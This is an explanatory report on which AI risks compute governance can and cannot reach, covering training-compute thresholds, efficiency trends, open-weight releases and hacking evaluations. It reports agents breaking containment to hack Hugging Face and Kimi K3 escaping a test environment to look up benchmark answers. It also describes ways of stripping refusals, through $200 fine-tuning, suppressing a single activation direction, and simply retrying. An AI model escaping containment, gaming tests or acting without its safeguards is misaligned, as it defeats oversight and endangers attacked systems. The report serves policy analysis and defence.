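# AI risks that compute governance cannot reach

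## What do controls on computing power act on?

Compute governance is the use of chips, data centres and records of computing power to monitor, steer or restrict artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Compute governance includes export bans on advanced chips and laws that put duties on developers whose training runs pass a certain size. The most capable models are produced in very large, expensive installations, and a government can find, count and restrict access to machines far more easily than it can control software or ideas. But many of the harms that people expect from AI, or already see, involve no large data centre, or involve one only once, early on.

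### Training, weights and inference

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. To train the model, a computer feeds it data, compares its predictions with the actual data, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. The first and by far the largest stage is pre-training, on a broad range of text or other data. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, further training on a small amount of new data, for instance to make the model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference.

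The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy, run and change the model. Some developers keep the file private and let others use the model only through their own service (a closed model). Others publish the file for anyone to download (an open-weight model).

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) warns against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. The difference is like that between the distance a car has travelled and its speed. An NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at full speed for a week.

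For language models a simple rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take about three months on 16,000 of NVIDIA's later H100 chips, each working at 30% of its peak speed.

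Inference skips the backward step and takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes around 8 × 10^14 FLOP, so Meta could have produced nearly 50 billion such answers with the compute it spent on training. At 16 bits per weight, the model's file takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Making the model is a huge industrial job, while copying it is trivial and using it once takes little compute. Nearly everything about the reach of compute controls follows from this difference.

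### The levers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues at length for acting on hardware. Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide because they use so much power and space, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and chips can be counted. Supply is also concentrated. When the paper came out, NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, built the lithography machines TSMC depends on. Data and algorithms lack these properties, and anyone can copy them once they are published.

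Export controls rely on the narrow supply chain for chips. In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted exports of the equipment used to make them. It revised the rules a year later, but they still did not cover gaming chips and other consumer hardware.

A training compute threshold acts on developers by setting an amount of training compute above which they have legal duties, such as reporting to a regulator or testing the model.

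Monitoring acts on whoever owns the machines. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. It also provided for cloud companies to identify foreign customers renting enough compute for a very large training run, a kind of check that bankers call "know your customer". President Trump revoked the order on entering office, as the law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts.

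### Thresholds in force in late 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, with a further year for companies to comply, according to Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Fines under the Act as a whole range from 7.5 million euros or 1.5% of turnover to 35 million euros or 7%. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026.

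California's law, SB 53, sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who trains a model above it, or starts to, counts as a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report when deploying the model, as the National Law Review explains. The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, fall only on developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Most of the law therefore applies only when both the model and the company are large, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) stresses. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws that are also built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with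 California's.

Crossing the compute threshold in California's SB 53 brings a developer under the law, but the law doesn't cover every dangerous event. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's view that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law defines a reportable incident largely by its outcome, so an event can go unreported however large the model is. For example, the theft of a model's weights qualifies if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

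### Why a threshold is only a filter

Training compute does not measure danger, as its defenders acknowledge. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy for risk". In their account, more compute goes with lower loss (the model's average prediction error), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but none of these links is tight. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and on how well society can absorb an attack.

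Training compute is still useful to regulators, mostly because they can get the figure early and with little effort. A developer can work it out before training starts from the planned size of the model and its data, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. For a given training method, a developer can't reduce compute without weakening the model. A compute threshold also spares small firms and universities, since a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million in chip time alone on Heim and Koessler's assumptions. Testing what a model can do would track risk better, but it takes more work and can't be done until there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute as an "initial filter" to decide which models get a closer look, and use the results of that look to decide which safeguards the developer must adopt. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly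 checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before it starts a full ecological risk assessment. Heim and Koessler add that most rules for AI should not depend on training compute.

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from the language model developer Cohere, is a good statement of the case against relying on compute thresholds. It argues that better data, fine-tuning and new designs raise capability without a matching rise in compute, and that risk depends on training data, safety work and the setting in which people use the model. One of its examples is that Llama 3 8B outperforms the much larger Falcon 180B. This example is a bit weaker than it looks, because the numbers in the names are parameter counts, while the laws measure training compute in FLOP. Falcon's developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion. By the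 6 × parameters × tokens rule, Falcon therefore used about five times as much compute, although it has more than twenty times as many parameters. That is still a lot of extra compute for a weaker model, so the example supports the paper's argument. But both models fall well short of 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison is weak evidence about models near the legal thresholds and better evidence about the many models below them.

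Cohere also complained that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds, so near-term risks would escape attention. But by 2025 outside analysts counted a few models above 10^26 FLOP, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the European threshold within months. The complaint in Brussels is now that a threshold chosen in 2023 covers too many models.

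Cohere worries that developers will game compute thresholds by managing how much compute they use instead of the risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a similar fear of a "regulatory cliff", with companies stopping just short of the threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. This holds as long as the method stays fixed, but less well if the developer moves effort from pre-training to later improvements. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total and many different parties do it repeatedly. The European and Californian rules count the later stages as well, which closes the loophole on paper but adds few FLOP to the count.

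The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Cohere also advises adding other measures to compute and updating the thresholds. They differ over which mistakes matter. If a threshold covers a harmless model, the evaluation that follows can correct the mistake at some expense, but if it misses a harmful one, no evaluation follows because nobody has a duty to do one. California's legislature acknowledged this gap in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), stating that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation.

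By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise on updating the law's definitions. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law), it must consider whether developers can tell early and easily that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Those criteria favour compute over any measure of what a model can do. Whatever compute threshold the department recommends, the law will probably still miss risks from models below it.

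### When compute controls have a grip

A control on compute can affect a harm only if causing that harm takes a lot of compute. The compute must be in places that a regulator can see, and there must be few enough of these places to monitor. The control must also take effect before the dangerous capability has spread.

Sastry and colleagues write that compute governance is effective when a given capability takes a great deal of compute, each unit of compute is expensive, and the work has to happen in a large data centre. Falling training costs weaken these conditions over time.

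The condition about timing comes from Sastry and colleagues' argument against regulating only the use of AI. One copy of a model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips, which makes it extremely difficult to find. People can share weights online, and spies or criminals can steal them. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments must also regulate development, where the compute is large enough to see. That seems right, but it means the controls have to take effect before the weights leave the developer. They compare training a model to enriching uranium, and the comparison is useful until that point, after which anyone with the file can copy the model, as nobody can do with enriched uranium.

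Controls on computing power still have some effect after a model is released. Serving a popular model to millions of people takes thousands of chips, and Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload. Someone who needs to run a powerful model on a huge scale to do harm will probably still have to rent or own hardware that a government could find, even if it is hard to monitor what runs on it.

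### The limits its advocates listed

Sastry and colleagues identify specialised models as one of the main gaps in compute governance, because they can be very good at one task with little training compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. If such a model could cause serious harm, a rule aimed at giant training runs would miss it, and a rule strict enough to include it would burden a lot of harmless work. The 2023 executive order tried to address this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but that threshold ended when the order was revoked.

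Changes made to a model after training are another gap in controls on computing power. Meta had worked to make Llama 2 Chat refuse harmful requests, and had published its weights. With one graphics chip and $200, researchers fine-tuned the model to answer the vast majority of such requests. A register of large training runs would not show a job that small.

Running a trained model a few times also takes little computing power. A user can get a protein structure from a handful of runs, and Sastry and colleagues imagine a future model that could help someone identify a new pathogen about as easily. By early 2024, the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 could already run on a phone, though slowly. They judge that compute governance cannot reliably reach the hardware needed to run small numbers of copies of such models, and that regulation will need other approaches. They would deliberately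 exclude consumer-scale computing from governance, to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power, and would use large, governable machines to build defences against misuse of the small ones.

### A test for being out of reach

A harm is beyond the reach of compute governance if no feasible compute rule would have prevented or reduced it. Feasible rules include those that no government has adopted yet, such as lower thresholds and closer checks on cloud customers, but not surveillance of every laptop and gaming card. Delaying a harm counts as reducing it, since a year's warning may be enough to fix vulnerable software or prepare a defence. Harms will often be partly within reach, because compute rules affect one stage of how they develop but not the others.

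Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. That took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twelfth of the current European threshold. A threshold of 10^23 would have covered it, along with a great many harmless models. If the duties above that threshold had included testing how a model behaves after someone fine-tunes its refusals away, Meta might have released the model differently or withheld the weights. The compute threshold would then have determined which models were regulated, while the rule on testing and release would have provided the protection. Once the weights were online, a compute rule could have stopped the $200 fine-tuning job only by monitoring individual graphics cards.

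## How fast do dangerous capabilities become cheap to train?

The law sets a training compute threshold at a fixed number, but the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year as developers find better network designs, training methods and data. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress. If a new method lets a developer match an older model with a quarter of the compute, the efficiency gain is 4×. The developer can also use the same compute as before to train a model that would have taken four times as much with the old method.

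Suppose training becomes more efficient by a factor r each year. A capability that first takes C₀ FLOP then takes this much after t years:

C₀ ÷ r^t

How soon a dangerous capability can be trained with less compute than a legal threshold, and later on a small group's budget, depends mostly on r, which nobody knows well.

### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given performance falls by 3× to 60× a year. The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. They counted only pre-training, and found that the compute needed halved about every eight months. Ho's later survey of the main estimates, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives that figure a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 64× a year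 on updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2× to 6× a year.

The high figure comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher took the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The results ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year, with a weighted average of 57× and a median of 16×.

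Some of those lines rest on only two or three models, so an accident can look like a trend. xAI used a great deal of compute to train Grok 3, the first model in the data to reach one of the levels. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less, a difference too large to reflect one week of progress. When a reader objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were inflating the result, Scher removed both, and the average fell to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The median therefore seems more robust than the 60× in the title. Scher's overall estimate is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

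In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They estimate the slope from a few families of models and treat any further improvement as algorithmic progress, which gives about 6× a year. They also tried Scher's more direct method, which gave estimates from 2× to 400× with a median of about 10×, but called it unreliable for lack of data. Scher replies that their main method also relies on little data, since just 12 of Meta's Llama models determine the slope. Both criticisms seem fair. The statistical approach can also be wrong because it assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any one time. Ho acknowledges a criticism that this could make one of his estimates up to nine times too high. His current best guess, in Epoch AI's survey, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to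 50×.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Scher distinguishes catching up with an existing model from progress at the frontier. A company that is catching up can train on the outputs of the model it is chasing, and it already knows that the capability is achievable. The catch-up rate matters most for the spread of a dangerous capability, so a figure for pre-training alone is probably too low. But benchmarks may overstate the abilities of newer models, because developers often train with those tests in mind. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also save training compute partly by using more compute at inference. A working range of roughly 10× to 20× a year seems reasonable, though Ho's and Scher's intervals both include 2×.

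Controlled experiments give much lower numbers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of published training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were mostly independent, so they combine to about 44×, or a little under 2× a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds a gain of about 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed. Patel and Han looked only at pre-training, and Gundlach's figure leaves out better data, so both figures are probably closer to a lower bound on catch-up than to an estimate of it.

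### Faster progress in 2026

These estimates rest on models released by 2025, and AI now does more of the research. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of how well its base models predict unseen text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses that record for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Until February 2026, the prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

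That does not mean r has risen sevenfold, because the error also falls when a company uses more compute. The pseudonymous gw thinks this may explain much of the jump (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and the jump then combined two years of ordinary research with a larger training run. We can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right. The curve also misses some progress because, as Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error.

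METR has also estimated that Anthropic's research sped up over the past year, and that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. In Tadepalli's model, software progress depends on both research labour and the compute used for experiments. When AI makes researchers faster, the company has a reason to buy more compute to test their ideas, and that compute accounts for part of the speed-up.

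If Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute would slow algorithmic progress as well as the training of large models. This is a point in favour of compute governance, and it's easy to miss if one treats r as fixed. Slower research at the largest companies would probably slow smaller developers too, since they learn from the leaders. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, describes an opposite "slipstream effect", in which frontier models automate AI research and so reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

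### What happens to a fixed threshold

California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP of training compute. For a capability that first appears in a model trained with that much, the table gives the time until a smaller amount is enough, if the yearly gain stays constant.

| Efficiency gain per year | Until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Until 10^23 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
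| 10× | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

Heim and Koessler put the chip time for 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million, so at the same rate a run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $70,000. Chip time also gets cheaper. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, reports that the number of operations a dollar could buy on AI hardware doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If that trend held and efficiency also improved 10× a year, the chip time for our capability would cost about $25,000 after three years.

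A developer could copy the capability without crossing California's threshold almost as soon as training methods improved. Copying it without crossing the European threshold would become possible after the time shown in the table's first column of results. To keep up, regulators would have to divide the threshold by r every year, and each cut would cover more harmless models. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more frontier models, but misses models trained with less compute that have the capabilities lawmakers were worried about when they set it.

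Lowering the threshold also stops working at some point. As Barnett notes, dangerous training would eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor, and in the extreme case on a single consumer graphics card. As a rough benchmark, one A100 running at 30% of its peak speed performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by 3× a year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would reach that level in about nine and a half years. If it fell by 10× a year, that would take about four and a half years.

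I wouldn't extrapolate the trend that far, and regulators shouldn't either, because small models have limited capacity. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than the one it learned from could have the same broad range of abilities.

### Who meets a dangerous capability first

Falling costs help the largest developers too. Heim and Pilz, summarising a paper they wrote with Nicholas Brown, distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance, because it takes less investment over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets the biggest spenders keep moving ahead, because the same investment buys better performance over time.

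The developers with the most compute will therefore usually reach a dangerous capability first. By the time a smaller company reaches it, the leaders may have found something more dangerous still. Heim and Pilz call the time before a capability spreads the "critical period", when leaders can warn governments and both can prepare defences. This is a strong argument for compute thresholds even if training costs fall quickly, since a threshold can cover the first model with a new capability. However, the critical period is very short if the leader publishes the model's weights.

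The length of this period also depends on how fast followers get more compute. Suppose a follower starts with a tenth of the compute the leader used, has equally good methods, and benefits from efficiency gains of 3× a year. With constant compute, it needs 2.1 years to match the leader's original model. If its compute also grows 5× a year, it needs only ten months. Export controls that stopped this growth completely would delay the follower by about 15 months. If efficiency gains were 60× a year instead, the delay would be less than two months. The value of chip controls as a way to gain time therefore depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains, which researchers can't estimate precisely.

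### Some gains need scale

The calculation assumes that efficiency gains are equally useful to everyone, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's survey, the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the gain is over 20,000×, mostly from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

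Part of what looks like steady invention may come from companies using more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if the benefit of one new method grows with compute, a researcher who measures progress over several years may mistake that growth for a series of new methods. On this view, a cap on training compute would also slow the measured gains in efficiency.

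The evidence for such large effects is still limited. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that AI companies probably compare each year's methods with the previous year's, so only one year's growth in compute can inflate the measured gain. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a measured gain of about 3× falls only to 2.5× when compute is held constant.

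Scale dependence also offers only limited reassurance about proliferation. Someone copying a capability that took 10^26 FLOP last year might train with 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, a scale at which transformers already have a huge advantage, so the effect holds back a hobbyist with a few graphics cards much more than a mid-sized company. Better data may even favour small developers. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text, and the datasets in their experiments were public.

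### Being behind can still be dangerous

Developers with much less compute tend to stay behind. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published by Epoch AI. Ho argues that better ideas probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so those with the most compute can also test the most ideas. Copying helps followers, but leaders copy from them too, and a follower still has to train a new model, which may take three months. Distillation probably narrows the gap severalfold without closing it.

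But a developer that stays a year behind the leader still gets each capability a year later, and can cause harm with it. DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months on at least some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and its speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

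How much that year matters depends on the harm. In cybersecurity, relative capability is very important because defenders with better models may find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers with weaker models can use them, though the fixes only help once they are installed. Heim and Pilz warn that biology may favour the attacker much more. A model good enough to help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous after a better one comes out. When capabilities are this hard to defend against, Heim and Pilz want governments to prepare early, including by planning ways to restrict access to compute if that would substantially delay the spread of those capabilities.

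## What can still be controlled once model weights are published?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them for free, so high training costs no longer limit who can obtain the model. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $4 million in chip time at Heim and Koessler's rate. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's general capability index. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150 and took perhaps eleven times as much compute to train.

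Kimi K2.5's training compute is also below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, as is that of other strong open models of that winter, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7. A rule on publishing weights that applied only above the threshold would not have covered any of the three.

### Why nobody can recall a model

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix a weakness after someone finds it, or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that publishing the weights permanently ends these options, because users can strip out safeguards, pass on copies and run the model on private machines.

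Moonshot published the weights of a much larger model, Kimi K3, in summer 2026. In August the model drew scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot can try to train that behaviour out of later models, but it can't change the copies people already have.

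The most capable published model sets the minimum capability available to everyone with the hardware to run it. A later release can raise this minimum, but nothing can lower it. If nine companies hold back a dangerous model and a tenth publishes one, the tenth company's model sets the minimum.

Some control remains over companies that run a published model for other people. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight. Few people own machines that can run it, so most users have to rent chips or pay a hosting company. K3's licence puts commercial obligations on such hosts, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, and a government could require them to keep safeguards on. Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, links to two companies that sell access to models with the refusals removed,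 so customers don't need the hardware or skill to remove them themselves. Companies like these are easier to find than someone running a model at home, and a rule on hosting might close them down in one country, but it wouldn't affect an attacker with their own servers.

### How far behind is the public minimum?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in time, by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's general index, which combines many benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a similar index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For hacking ability, AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry)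 used an Epoch AI index for cybersecurity.

| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
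| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary partly because they are measured on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, was 64 days behind when its weights were published on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no open model had beaten it in the intervening 29 days. Raschka's figures for other models on their release days range from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. These figures count only closed models that the public could use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

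It isn't clear that the gap is closing. Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026, while AISI's figure for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Barry's later figure is near the top of that range, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

### Why Kimi K3 looked both close and far behind

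K3 came close to the best Western models on popular general benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. But AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got very different results when they tested K3's hacking ability in July.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested the open model K3 on ExploitBench, which contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each vulnerability into a working attack and gets credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model before it. K3 never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network,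 a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which the average doesn't show. The best closed models did so in six or seven. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone gives it access to the network. The simulation was easier than a real attack, since it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But a one-in-ten success rate may be enough for someone planning to attack many weak targets.

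The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for the mismatch. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, that is, training K3 on its outputs. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of its models' answers would contain plenty of general programming but very little about attacks. This is speculation, but if it's right, the safeguards on a closed model also limited an open model's hacking skills for a while. The effect probably wouldn't last, since a developer can teach those skills in other ways.

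Hacking tests also differ a lot from one another. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and K3 has since done the same, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In November 2026, BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranked models on 100 web applications whose source code they could not see. Claude Opus 5, a closed model, solved 22, and the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 12, the same number as OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models it covers, that test shows hardly any gap between open and closed models.

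Closed models also give an attacker less of a practical advantage than the test figures suggest. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so for some requests the open model may be more useful.

### What a few months are worth

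AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, much like Heim and Pilz's critical period. That time can be too short even when a fix already exists. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per release. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received the update. GLM-5.3 managed this despite being six or seven months behind the frontier on Barry's measure.

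Open models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### Do safeguards survive publication?

Once a model's weights are published, its developer mostly cannot ensure that it keeps refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning removed refusals from Llama 2 Chat for $200, and later research showed that fine-tuning may not be necessary. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that refusing depended largely on one pattern in each model's internal activity. Suppressing this pattern stopped most refusals with little damage to other abilities. The results are less certain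 for the largest models, where the procedure can make the model noticeably worse.

Published models often have few safeguards to remove. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

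Researchers have tried to train models so that their refusals resist tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a method that simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and rewards the model for keeping its safeguards. The safeguards survived hundreds of steps of further training. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) shows that small changes to the attack could break this defence and a similar one. Attackers can privately test as many ways of fine-tuning the model as they like and need only one that works, so a developer has to anticipate them all.

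A more promising idea is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' other abilities did not suffer, and fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats mostly failed to restore the missing knowledge, a far better result than earlier defences achieved. However, this much fine-tuning takes only about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, or a day and a half on one A100 chip at 30% of its peak speed. A well-equipped attacker could do much more if they could collect the text. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might be able to look up what it was never taught.

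### Moonshot's experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tested a form of data removal on a model near the frontier. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as this training increased. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both when training the version it planned to publish, but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

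It then compared the two versions on an internal test built from recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing with the usual protections switched on. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81.0%. Constantin reports that the original K3 had solved 33.3%.

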